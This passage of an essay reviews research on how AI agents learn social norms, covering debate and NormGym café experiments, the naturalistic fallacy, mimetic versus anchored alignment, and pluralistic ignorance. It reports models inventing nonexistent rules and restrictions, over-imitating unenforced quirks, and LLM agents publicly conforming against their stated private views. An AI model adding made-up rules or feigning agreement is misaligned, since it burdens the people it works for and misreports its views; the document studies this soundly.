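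In the simplest version, which Wynn and colleagues call memory-only, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates to help it. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, rarely followed the norm as the newcomer, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also mostly failed to follow norms in this version.

Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, which rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it and can run on a different, more capable model. They tried four designs.

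| Module | What it works from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Past conversations | Rewrites the message to match the patterns in them |
| Infer + Edit | Conversations between agents who follow the norm | Writes a short description of the norm, then rewrites the message to satisfy it |
| Theory of Mind | Responses from the background agents and the newcomer | Estimates what each background agent believes the norm is, combines these estimates with its own guess, then rewrites the message |
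| Contrastive | Conversations that follow the norm, and newcomer messages that met with refusal | Looks for the feature that separates the two, describes the norm, then rewrites the message |

The modules made the newcomer much better at following norms, and Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory alone is not enough. But differences in the prompts may explain part of the improvement more simply. The memory-only newcomer is told to re-establish dialogue if others avoid discussion, but not that a norm might exist. Three of the modules are told to look for a norm, and Direct Edit is told to match what the others do. A person who didn't know there was a rule to find might also attribute the silence to rudeness.

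Direct Edit had the highest average, following the norm about 61% of the time, although it never states a rule. Infer + Edit ranged from 6% to 63% depending on the model that ran it. Across the modules, Gemma 4 31B, a larger Google model, averaged 69%, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. In a smaller test on six norms, Wynn and colleagues had the Theory of Mind module also estimate what the others thought of the newcomer, which raised its score only from 20.0% to 21.1%.

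A low score can mean that a module misidentified the norm or that it identified the norm correctly but couldn't follow it. Norms that required inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase averaged 61%, while those that required using a word an exact number of times averaged 17%. Counting words while writing is difficult for a language model even when it has identified the rule. The Contrastive module's editing instructions also specify plain text without special characters, which may explain some of the norms it never followed, since many norms require a symbol or an emoji.

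### Copying the quirks along with the norm

To test attribution, Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents quirks that nobody enforced. For example, every agent might have to include a smiley face, while one also writes in lower case and another often uses exclamation marks. The researchers then measured how often the newcomer copied any of the quirks.

The better a module followed the norm, the more quirks it copied, and many modules reproduced quirks more often than they followed the norm. Theory of Mind and Contrastive, which use the newcomer's own messages for comparison, copied somewhat less. In one debate where the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module's description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", and gave all four a purpose, such as using the lightning bolt to mark paragraphs. In another debate, the norm was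 to include a star, but the Contrastive module inferred that every message had to include "velmish".

These errors are less surprising given what each module had to work with. Direct Edit followed its instructions when it copied the quirks, and Infer + Edit learned from agents who never broke the norm. The other two modules also saw messages that the background agents had refused to answer. But a newcomer's first messages lack both the norm and the quirks, so comparing them with everyone else's can't show which absence caused the refusal. Savarimuthu and colleagues' learner had the same difficulty telling eating from littering.

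The newcomer could have found out by leaving out one feature at a time. If the others still answered a message without a star, the star was not the norm. Wynn and colleagues recommend that future systems work out whether a message would still have been refused without a given feature. But their newcomer had little reason to experiment as long as copying had no downside, because a message with every feature was sure to include the right one. Copying everything was a cautious policy, like a robot staying out of a permitted corridor because it can take another route.

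The researchers' method of counting may also exaggerate how much the modules copied. They counted an interaction as over-imitation if it contained any one of several quirks, which is easier than satisfying one particular norm. Some quirks, such as using the word "side", could also appear by chance. Modules often scored higher on quirks than on norms, but for these reasons the comparison is not very informative. The written descriptions are better evidence, because in them modules presented several quirks as requirements.

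Wynn and colleagues next gave the newcomer a reason not to copy everything, much as the child psychologists had done with children. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. They also gave the background agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet, which takes up about half of the word limit, and kept the emoji or whatever else the norm required.

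Instead, accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all combinations of module and model. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than 50% with every module. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning was mostly indiscriminate imitation.

The size of the drop supports them, but the experiment changed the quirks as well as their cost. A lightning bolt is harder to notice among sonnets and timelines than among stars, so some modules may have failed to find the norm. The comparison with children is also loose. The children could see that copying would destroy someone's property, and the adult's introduction had indicated whether the activity was a convention. Nobody has shown that preschoolers would do better than the models if given a word limit and a silent audience. Even so, the children responded to the cost by copying the costly step less often,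 whereas the models also lost much of the norm.

### Fifty arbitrary norms in a simulated café

Li and colleagues tested stronger models and made the sanctions easier to see. In NormGym, a newcomer enters a small simulated world, such as a café on a grid, where it can move one square at a time or wait. It must reach two goals in order, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Six to ten agents are present at a time, and their shirt colours show which of three social groups they belong to. If an agent breaks the hidden norm, a red cross immediately appears on it for one step.

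The 50 norms belong to four families. Access norms restrict where anyone may go, such as which door to leave by. Procedure norms govern how or when an agent may act, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, which may have to zigzag away from the counter. Allocation norms assign shared resources. For example, agents in orange shirts may sit only in the top-left corner.

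The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. Li and colleagues tell it that a norm may apply, and after each step it records its best guess and its confidence. One background agent ignores the norm so the newcomer can see what happens to offenders. Li and colleagues then freeze the final guess and run six tests, three in the same café with new starting positions and goals, and three in a different layout, such as a pharmacy. They arrange each test so the shortest route breaks the norm. A test counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation.

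The table gives the percentage of joint successes. The figures for the four families come from the layout that the newcomer already knew.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, seen layout | All norms, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
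| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human performance on each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not finding the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. The two best models did almost as well in new layouts as in the café, so they had learned something more general than a safe route. The differences between models within a family of norms are less reliable, because each family contains only 11 to 16 norms and each model had only one learning period per norm.

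The human figure of 88% counts only the best performance on each norm. Li and colleagues had 50 people each try two of 25 randomly chosen norms, which makes about four attempts per norm. If every attempt had a 41% chance of complete success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks, as the researchers meant it to, but not that the average person does better than Claude Opus 5.

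Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary reinforcement learner for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, one version completed every task in the café but broke the norm in most tests. With penalties, it mostly learned to avoid actions that might be punished. It waited on more than half of its steps, and its joint success was still only 8%.

### Learning from one's own mistakes, and little else

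The models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the agents kept breaking the norm and so kept receiving evidence. Li and colleagues found that the guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw others break the norm, and hardly at all after it watched others comply. Human participants, by contrast, said they had relied mainly on watching others or on both kinds of evidence.

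Some of this difference would be reasonable in any learner. As with the ten doors, an act that complies with a prohibition is usually weak evidence for it, whereas a sanction singles out a particular act. But the models also overlooked strong evidence. At step 40 of one learning period, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. By step 96, it had seen other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it gave up the belief only when it was penalised itself.

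Any one of those unpunished moves should have disproved the supposed norm, because every violation in NormGym brings a red cross. Even if the model had allowed for the occasional missed violation, as Cranefield and colleagues do, each move would have made the norm about 50 times less probable relative to no norm. A short memory doesn't explain the mistake either, because the other agents made about three such moves per step.

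But memory may explain part of why the models learned less from others' violations. According to the prompts that Li and colleagues publish, the newcomer's written record notes when it was penalised and keeps up to five of its older penalties. Other agents' penalties appear only as crosses in the current picture, unless the model mentions them in its reasoning. A fairer comparison would record both kinds of penalty the same way.

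A model that learns mainly from its own violations loses much of the benefit of observation. One reason to have a care robot watch people was to spare the residents from its experiments, but a robot that revises its beliefs only after a reprimand has to break each rule to learn it.

The models also listed many rules that didn't exist. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the rules in each model's final guess. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules. Of the rules it listed, 43% had nothing to do with the norm and another 29% repeated the instructions it had been given. In one case it correctly inferred that the queue had to bend left, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. GPT-5.6 Sol listed fewer rules, and by its own judgement 34% of them were at least partly correct.

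Claude Opus 5 still had the highest joint success, presumably because unnecessary restrictions do little harm in a café with room to walk around. The measure counts false rules only if they stop the newcomer from reaching its goals. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer likewise accepted more false norms than real ones.

Training on similar norms helped only a little. Li and colleagues further trained, or fine-tuned, Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that processes pictures and text, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. After training on each task separately, the model chose the right norm from a list 47% of the time, up from 17%, and a good permitted move 56% of the time, up from 26%. Its judgments of whether another agent's move broke the norm were correct 80% of the time, up from 53%.

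These gains hardly carried over to the full test, where the model had to work out the norm itself and then follow it. Training on moves and judgements together gave the best result, raising joint success from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 tests). The fine-tuned models still barely changed their beliefs after watching others. A larger model might benefit more, but Li and colleagues didn't try one.

### Why one experiment found more copying than the other

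NormGym also tests attribution. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. Depending on the norm, the agents all left by the same door or paused after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still had a perfect score on six of the eight norms, and it never concluded that the habit was the norm.

The model did worse on the other two norms, each of which forbade using a particular door. In one case, it missed the rule about the door and invented rules about queueing and right of way to explain the habit of pausing, though it didn't mistake the habit itself for the norm.

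This result looks much better than the indiscriminate copying that Wynn and colleagues found. Gillian Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek co-wrote both papers, but the experiments differ in several ways that would affect the outcome.

| | Wynn and colleagues | Li and colleagues, test with added habits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Small newcomer, with modules run by models such as Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Norms | Drawn from a list that includes some the models rarely followed | Eight that the model had already mastered |
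| Sanction | Refusal to answer, which only the newcomer ever experiences | Red cross on any offender |
| What counts against the model | Copying any quirk | Breaking the norm, missing a goal, or naming the habit as the norm |

The choice of norms favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, whose average joint success was 44%. A model is probably harder to mislead about norms it finds easy, so the test doesn't show how a habit would affect the model when it is struggling to find the norm.

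The sanctions in NormGym were also easier to learn from. A red cross appears right after one of five possible moves, whereas a refusal in the debates follows a whole message with hundreds of features. The newcomer in NormGym can also move without pausing and see that it receives no cross, which gives it evidence from its own conduct, the kind the models use best. In the debates, the background agents always follow the norm, so the newcomer never sees another agent sanctioned for breaking it.

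The two teams also defined failure differently. A newcomer in NormGym that followed the norm and also paused like everyone else would still have succeeded if it reached its goals in time. By that standard, a module that added both the required lightning bolt and an unnecessary star would also have succeeded. The results therefore differ less than they first appear to. Claude Opus 5's long lists of false rules suggest that strong models also believe in more rules than a community enforces.

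To find out whether the model or the conditions matter more, researchers would need to test strong models with silent sanctions and weak models with visible ones. Both teams came close to doing this. Wynn and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet with silent sanctions, and it mostly failed, but its instructions didn't mention that there might be a norm. Li and colleagues tested four small models with visible sanctions, shown as red crosses. None exceeded 3.3% joint success in the café, but none completed more than half of the task goals either.

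The evidence so far suggests only that a strong model can usually disregard a shared habit if it knows there is a norm to find, can already learn that norm, and sees every violation punished at once. Neither experiment shows that a strong model could tell a rule from a habit in a care home, where a nurse may frown late, frown at someone other than the person who broke the rule, or say nothing.

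## Why a common practice need not be a right one

Suppose a care robot could separate the common room's enforced rules from its habits without a single mistake. Its designer would still have to decide whether the robot should follow those rules. A short argument seems to settle the matter:

1. Most people here do X.
2. So X is the norm here.
3. So a newcomer here ought to do X.

A common practice (a descriptive norm) may be only a regularity, so an observer needs evidence that people approve of it and expect it of each other before inferring a norm. Reprimands often provide that evidence, so an observer may be able to get it by continuing to watch.

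Watching can't close the gap between norm and duty. "X is the norm here" states a fact about a community, even if the norm concerns right and wrong. Philosophers usually credit David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century, with the point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to machines that learn from people. They call the mistake the naturalistic fallacy. Since philosophers disagree about how far it extends, they adopt a modest version:

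Nc ∧ Gc → Np

Here Nc means that the conclusion is normative (it guides action, like "you ought not to murder"), Gc that the premises ground it, and Np that at least one premise is normative. Gc excludes arguments whose conclusion follows logically but whose premises don't support its normative part. For example, "few people tell the truth" implies "either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical", but only because it implies the first half. It gives no support to the claim that deception is ethical.

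On this account, "many people find deception unethical" is as factual as "the grass is green". A robot that recorded every frown and nod in a building would know what people there approve of, but it couldn't infer from that record alone that it ought to approve of the same things. The designer can make the argument valid by adding a premise, such as "a newcomer ought to follow the norms of the community it joins", but that premise is a moral claim, which more observation can't establish.

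### Milk, cheating, slavery and a hurried breakfast

Putting milk in coffee is common and harmless, but the argument fails at its first step because coffee drinkers don't demand it of each other. A robot that overlooked this might pour milk for a resident who takes her coffee black. Keeping to the right on a busy path is also harmless, and Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to do it by watching pedestrians. The wheelchair should keep right because on the other side it would get in people's way, and it is wrong to do that needlessly. This moral premise is easy to miss because it is so uncontroversial, but without it the pedestrians' habit would not show that the wheelchair should keep right.

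Cheating is also common. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, cite research showing that most people cheat by a small but significant amount. People also disapprove of cheating, so a learner that paid attention to sanctions should not mistake it for a norm. Slavery is a harder case because, as Kim and colleagues point out, some societies have generally practised and condoned it. An observer there would have seen the practice, the approval, and the punishment of those who resisted, and would have correctly concluded that a norm existed. The mistake would have been to infer that people ought to follow that norm, and a learner that identified norms more accurately would have made this mistake more reliably.

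People can also regret what they all do. Suppose the staff hurry residents through breakfast because the morning shift is understaffed, and most wish they could take longer. Hurrying is not a norm here, because nobody demands it or would complain if a nurse took more time. But a robot could easily mistake it for one, because everyone does it the same way and gives up a pleasant conversation to do it. If the robot copied them, it would rush residents even when it had plenty of time. If the staff instead scolded slow colleagues while privately wishing they didn't have to, hurrying would be a norm, but one that most of them rejected.

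### People who take the common for the required

People themselves often treat a common practice as a required one. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* summarises a study by Roberts, Gelman and Ho in which children aged 4 to 13 heard that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained why in phrases such as "that's not allowed".

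That phrase could mean two things. The children may have concluded that the group had a rule about music, a reasonable guess if groups that behave alike often have rules. Or they may have thought that the member was doing wrong regardless of how the group felt about it, which would be the naturalistic fallacy. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking the children whether the choice would still be wrong if nobody in the group minded.

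Adults show a similar tendency. When people in 30 European countries judged questionable behaviour such as casual sex or paying cash to avoid taxes, their judgements of how common it was correlated positively with their judgements of how justifiable it was. The correlation could have several causes. For example, someone who evades tax may want to believe both that everyone does it and that it is excusable. But *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reports that the evidence for the tendency is not only correlational.

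If people disapprove of whatever is unusual, they may disapprove of a newcomer who departs from a mere habit, and the habit can become a norm. Frequency is then better evidence of a norm than logic alone would suggest, but it is no better evidence of what is right. A designer who checked what a robot had learned from people's conduct by asking them what was right might partly get the same information twice, since their answers could also reflect what is common.

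### Copying people or holding to principles

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways of giving a machine values. In mimetic alignment, the machine imitates what people do, prefer or say. Anchored alignment ties the machine's conduct to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from well-known exceptions such as lying to a gunman about where his intended victim is.

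Their main example of failed imitation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. People sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. The wheelchair did better because it learned from considerate pedestrians. Kim and colleagues suggest that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle and become a "demon wheelchair". They classify it as a hybrid of the mimetic and the anchored, because it learned by imitation but its makers had chosen a setting in which people behaved well.

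Leaving something out of the data is also a moral choice. Moral Machine, a website created by the MIT Media Lab, has collected more than 30 million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. If people in some culture valued members of a minority less, a car that followed their answers would be less likely to save them. Designers can avoid this by not asking about race. But Kim and colleagues object that the results would then misdescribe the culture, and that no one would have checked whether its other preferences were ethical. Putting a question to a vote doesn't make the answer right either. In 1838, Pennsylvania legislators voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

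A defender of imitation could add the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they call the premise self-defeating because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. This objection is strong against copying conduct but weaker against learning from reprimands, because people's reprimands usually reflect their idea of right more closely than their conduct does. But reprimands can also teach bad norms, since people in a society that condones slavery also reprimand those who help slaves escape.

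Kim and colleagues recommend a hybrid approach in which moral principles determine which facts matter and observation establishes those facts. Under their principle of generalisation, a person must be able to act on her reasons even if everyone with the same reasons did likewise. Suppose she steals a watch from an open display because she wants it and can get away with it. If everyone did this, shops would tighten security and she would no longer get away with it, so the theft violates the principle. Forcing one's way into traffic satisfies the principle in places where drivers accept it, because people there already do it and the traffic still flows. Drivers elsewhere consider the same manoeuvre wrong, so a machine has to observe local drivers to know whether they accept it.

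Generalisation alone would not be enough, because slavery was already general in the societies that practised it. A slave owner who cited local acceptance might pass the test just as the driver does. Another of Kim and colleagues' principles would rule slavery out, because it forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed or implied consent. But a machine might misjudge consent. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who drive may implicitly consent to the customs of the road. In a home where staff punish residents for complaining, a machine could mistake the residents' silence for the same kind of consent.

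Someone also has to choose the principles. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral principles. Observation can help show what people believe and what they might accept, but not that the principles ought to be fair.

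### Why an inferred reward is not a norm

A machine could learn from well-behaved people and still not learn their norms. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) make this objection to inverse reinforcement learning in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*. People judge an act partly by the agent's intentions and reasons, by the norms that apply, and by what else the agent could have done. The inferred reward function need not represent any of these separately.

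People can follow the same norm by doing different things. One person who sees someone in pain may call a nurse, while another holds the sufferer's hand. Someone in a queue can explain that she wants a ticket, which is her reason for being there, or that this is how a queue works, which is the norm. A machine that has only learned to stand behind the last person can give neither explanation. According to *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, it can express only that the action is the best one in that context, which needn't mean that any norm requires it.

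Arnold and colleagues also describe a simulated shop in which a trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper. A shoplifter keeps the trinket's value but incurs a penalty of 100 if someone catches her. If the probability of that is p, and the small cost of spending time in the shop is ignored, the choices are worth:

buying = 60 − 30 = 30

stealing = 60 − 100p

Stealing therefore has a higher expected reward than buying if p is below 30%. Arnold and colleagues point out that a machine that learned from such shoppers would learn to shoplift. Even with correct figures, the reward function would leave out the norm. When p is exactly 30%, the price and the expected penalty each reduce the reward by 30. But the shopkeeper is happy for people to pay the price and forbids them to steal, however willing they are to risk the penalty. A reward function that contains only the price and the expected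 penalty can't represent this difference.

This criticism applies less to learners such as those of Cranefield and colleagues or Oldenburg and Tan, which represent each norm explicitly. Arnold and colleagues argue that a machine needs explicit norms for social coordination and moral reasoning with people. They would combine these norms with learning, using ethical rules to limit what the machine picks up from bad behaviour.

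Kim and colleagues object that such limits do not solve the original problem. Within the limits, the machine either learns facts, which imply no duties, or treats observed norms as duties, which repeats the naturalistic fallacy. The logic is correct, but a designer could state the missing premise openly, as "follow local norms unless they break these rules". That premise would work well for norms about queues and corridors. Where the local norm is slavery or punishing people who complain, the machine would reject it only if the designer's rules covered the harm.

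### Taking part in norms that change

Gillian Hadfield, who defined normative competence, and her collaborators argue that no fixed set of values is enough to guide a machine's behavior, because communities keep changing their norms and disagree about how to apply them. People once had no duty to wear seat belts, for example, but now they do. General principles also leave many cases open. A software agent that chooses a shop's suppliers might have to decide whether to keep buying from a firm that ignores a court order, or whether to drop one because a local politician asks.

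On this view, an agent should predict what its community will condemn and also help uphold the community's norms, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. If software agents replaced human customers and ignored violations, firms would have less reason to comply. This is a serious reply to those who want to base machines' behavior on principles, because developers who chose the principles for millions of agents could take away some of a community's power to decide and revise its own norms.

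Hadfield and her collaborators say the ability an agent would need resembles Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined, fair-minded and well-informed observer whose judgement a person consults before acting. In Smith's account, a moral person tries to avoid deserving blame as well as receiving it. The spectator would therefore condemn a theft that nobody will discover, whereas the shoplifter in the simulated shop considers only the chance of a penalty.

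If the spectator applies the community's standards, it would approve of slavery in a society that condones it. Any better standards must come from somewhere else. Hadfield's answer concerns democracies, whose institutions should respect people's equal worth and be accountable to their members. A duty to follow a democracy's norms can rest on how its members make and revise them. This premise is much more plausible than "do what most people do", but it is still a moral one. It also gives a robot little reason to help enforce a care home's rules if the residents have no say in them.

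### A learner that chooses whom to resemble

A learner can work out other people's values without adopting them. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model these as separate processes. In their model, a moral theory is a set of weights on reasons for caring about someone. The person may be oneself, a relative, a member of the same group, someone who returns favours, a member of a wider circle of cooperators, or simply a human being. For anyone other than oneself, the weight that agent i gives to person j's welfare is:

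α(i, j) = φ(i, j) + Σ w(i, p) × f(p, i, j)

Here w(i, p) is the weight that i puts on principle p, and f is 1 if that relationship holds between i and j and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the principles. The term φ covers feelings that the principles don't explain, such as a child's attachment to a caregiver.

The learner watches people trade one person's welfare against another's, and uses Bayesian inference to estimate their weights. Because it learns principles, it can predict how someone who favours relatives will treat a cousin the learner has never seen. It then adjusts its own weights to resemble those of the people it values, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call external alignment. The learner L maximises:

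−Σ α(L, i) × Σ (w(L, p) − w(i, p))²

The outer sum runs over people and the inner one over principles. Suppose the learner has equal and fixed regard for two people, one of whom puts a weight of 0.8 on group membership and the other 0.2. The learner will settle on 0.5. If its regard for the second person is three times as high, it will settle on 0.35. It can therefore end up closer to an admired minority than to the majority. But it always settles between values that other people already hold, so it could never be the first to object to a practice that everyone accepts.

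Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add internal alignment, in which the learner changes its principles to fit its feelings about particular people. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, whose principles exclude black people from his concern, but who grows close to Jim, a runaway slave. Huck can resolve the conflict by giving more weight to humanity in general, which also makes him care more about people he has never met.

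In simulations with 20 agents, all the agents began by favouring relatives and members of their own group. In each generation, some became attached to an agent other than their caregiver. When 25% did so and chose that agent at random, impartial principles predominated after three generations. When 25% did so but mostly chose agents they already met often, the change took around ten generations. When only 5% formed these attachments, little changed, however they chose. Without internal alignment, values barely changed.

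The model shows how a learner that begins by observing a community can come to reject what the community does. But the same process can make people's values narrower. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show that hatred of one person can make an impartial learner more partial, and they note that a demagogue can influence followers much as a saint can. Their simulated societies may have become more impartial, and stayed so, partly because the new attachments were all positive. The model explains moral change but does not measure whether a change is for the better.

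Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest building machines that learn values in this way, starting from a broad set of abstract principles. The designer would have to choose those principles and decide whom the machine should value at first. The machine's values would not depend entirely on what it observed, because the model assumes a built-in inclination to care about others. Observation would help set how much weight the machine gives other people, but would not justify giving them any.

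### Knowing a norm, expecting a penalty and caring about either

Knowing a norm, predicting its enforcement and being motivated to follow it are separate. A shoplifter may know that people forbid stealing, correctly estimate the chance of a penalty, and steal anyway. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* draws part of this distinction. An agent that knows a norm complies with it only if the norm is its reason for acting. A robot that stays out of a corridor because its wheels slip there is not complying with a norm.

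A robot can learn norms by observation, though it may misidentify them. It can also learn to predict enforcement, since many reprimands are visible. However, a norm can still hold when nobody enforces it. If the night staff never object when someone uses the forbidden door, a robot may correctly predict that nothing will happen to it if it uses the door at night, but it would be wrong to conclude that the residents no longer mind.

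Observation can't give a robot its motive to comply with a norm, which in Oldenburg and Tan's formula is C(ν), the cost an agent attaches to violating norm ν. The robot may learn from watching people how much they mind a violation, but its designer has to decide how much weight the robot should give it. If the robot avoids only penalties, it will break good rules when nobody is looking. If it gives all violations equal weight, it will uphold a rule against complaining as faithfully as a rule against reading residents' letters. To treat those rules differently, it needs a reason to think one of them is bad, and it can't get that reason from a log of what people do and punish alone.

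## When the majority's conduct misleads

Suppose the care robot's designer supplies the missing premise by telling the robot to follow the home's norms unless they harm someone. The robot still has to find out what those norms are. What most residents do is an obvious guide, but it can mislead the robot even if the robot sees every exit and every reprimand accurately.

### One building, two groups

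Suppose the left door of the common room leads past a prayer room, and residents of one faith have a rule against using that door. Nobody expects the other residents to follow the rule. In a week, the robot counts 100 exits, 80 by the right door and 20 by the left. Members of the faith made 60 of the 100 exits, all by the right door. The other residents made 40, half by each door, because they find both equally convenient.

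A robot that ignores the difference between the groups applies the odds calculation to the total. With the same compliance rate (0.9) and starting odds (0.5) as in the earlier two-door example, and with conduct as the only evidence, the odds that the ban applies to everyone are:

0.5 × 1.9⁸⁰ × 0.1²⁰ ≈ 100

The robot is now almost certain of a nonexistent ban on everyone, and it counts 20 harmless exits as violations. If its designer wanted it to help uphold the home's norms, it might reprimand people for something that nobody minds.

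Letting the robot estimate the compliance rate from the same log would make the mistake worse. A rate of 0.6 predicts 80 exits in 100 by the right door, so a universal ban that many people ignore fits the total exactly. The table compares this explanation with a ban that applies only to members of the faith. Under the narrower ban, the other residents' 40 exits are as probable as they would be without any ban, so they leave the odds unchanged.

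| Candidate norm | Compliance rate | Odds against "no norm" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use the left door | 0.9 | About 100 to 1 |
| Nobody may use the left door | 0.6 | About 120 million to 1 |
| Members of the faith may not use the left door | 0.9 | About 3 × 10¹⁶ to 1 |

The narrower ban fits so much better that the robot should prefer it even if it initially rated a ban on everyone a million times more probable.

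Reactions would also count against the universal ban. Nobody objects when the other residents use the left door, and each silence divides the odds by a further 50 or so. Two silences would bring odds of 100 to 1 below even. But if the only alternative the robot considers is no ban at all, it will adopt that, and may then lead a member of the faith past the prayer room.

The robot can find the right answer only if it can express it. Cranefield and colleagues used six forms of norm, which refer to places and the order in which people visit them, but not to who is visiting. Oldenburg and Tan assume that every agent is subject to the same norms, but their norms can mention an agent's appearance, as in "if you look like a cleaner, clean the river". This works only for groups that the learner can recognise, and it may not be able to tell a resident's faith from their appearance.

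Too much freedom to define groups causes the opposite problem. Suppose a ban applies to everyone and five people break it. A robot that can define groups in any way could put those five in their own group, conclude that the ban doesn't apply to them, and never find a violation. It should therefore consider only groups that it has some other reason to distinguish, such as people who dress alike, do the same job or eat together.

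### A norm that most people privately reject

Even in a community with only one group, the majority's conduct can mislead an observer about what people approve of. In pluralistic ignorance, most members privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it. The care home's staff would be an example if each disliked the rule of hurrying breakfast but thought the others approved of it.

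The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) found pluralistic ignorance about drinking among college students. In four studies, they compared students' own attitudes to alcohol with their estimates of other students' attitudes. Students typically believed they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student, and even than their own friends. This belief could not be right in general, because students as a whole can't be less comfortable than their own average. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) describes the result as a false consensus that keeps a drinking culture going despite widespread private discomfort.

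Prentice and Miller also found that, over a semester, male students' attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, while female students' didn't change. A mistaken belief about what others approve of can therefore become more accurate as people adjust to it. Fitting in may also have had social benefits. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) review earlier research which found that students who binged neither too often nor too seldom had more intimate relationships with their peers. An observer who saw both the drinking and the friendships would have even more reason to think that students approved.

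*Misperceived Social Norms*, by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), studied married women's work in Saudi Arabia. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), a paper on search systems that summarises the study, reports that about 15% of Saudi women were in the labour force and about 4% of the wives in the sample had observable employment. In a survey experiment, the researchers found that most young married men privately supported wives working outside the home and underestimated how many other men did too. An observer who saw how few wives worked might well have concluded that husbands disapproved. YS notes that simply telling people what others privately believed quickly changed behaviour.

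Watching the wives or their husbands for longer would not have revealed this. Suppose a robot compares two hypotheses about a norm in the care home. In one, residents follow the norm and approve of it. In the other, they follow it just as often but privately reject it. Both hypotheses predict the same exits with the same probabilities, so even a thousand exits would leave the odds between them unchanged. Seeing reprimands may not help either, because people who believe that everyone else supports a rule may enforce it to appear loyal.

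The robot would be right that a norm exists, since on Bicchieri's account the expectations that sustain a norm can be mistaken. Its mistake would be to assume that people who follow and enforce the norm also approve of it. If it then defended the norm on their behalf, it would be defending something most of them would like to drop, and its own compliance would give each of them another reason to feel alone in wanting this.

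Someone who breaks a rule when nobody else is around provides a little more evidence of what they think of it. But people also break rules they approve of, out of laziness or haste, so a nurse who lingers over breakfast on a quiet Sunday may still think staff should hurry. People who know a robot is watching may also behave differently than they would alone.

YS tested whether pluralistic ignorance also arises among language models, in 100 scenarios such as a meeting about returning to the office five days a week. Each scenario had 20 agents. YS gave 16 of them private reasons to oppose the policy, told them that others seemed to support it, and gave them the goal of fitting in. It told the other four to express sincere support. In two rounds of discussion, between 64% and 94% of the opponents conformed in public, depending on the model. Without the instruction to fit in or the statement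 about others' support, the range was still 52% to 92%.

These figures probably overstate how often agents pretended to agree. YS scored statements by keywords and counted neutral ones as conforming, so an agent that avoided taking sides counted the same as one that praised the policy. Keyword scoring is also prone to error, though in a check with one model, human ratings showed more conformity than the keyword scores did.

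A further test put the agents in much the same position as an observing robot. After the discussion, YS privately asked the opponents of the policy what share of agents opposed it. The correct share was 80%, but the average estimates were 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. The agents underestimated the opposition even though they could count themselves as opponents, which an outside observer could not do. However, one of YS's supporting figures must be wrong, because it implies that almost none of the Kimi agents estimated less than 50%, which is impossible if their average was 42%.

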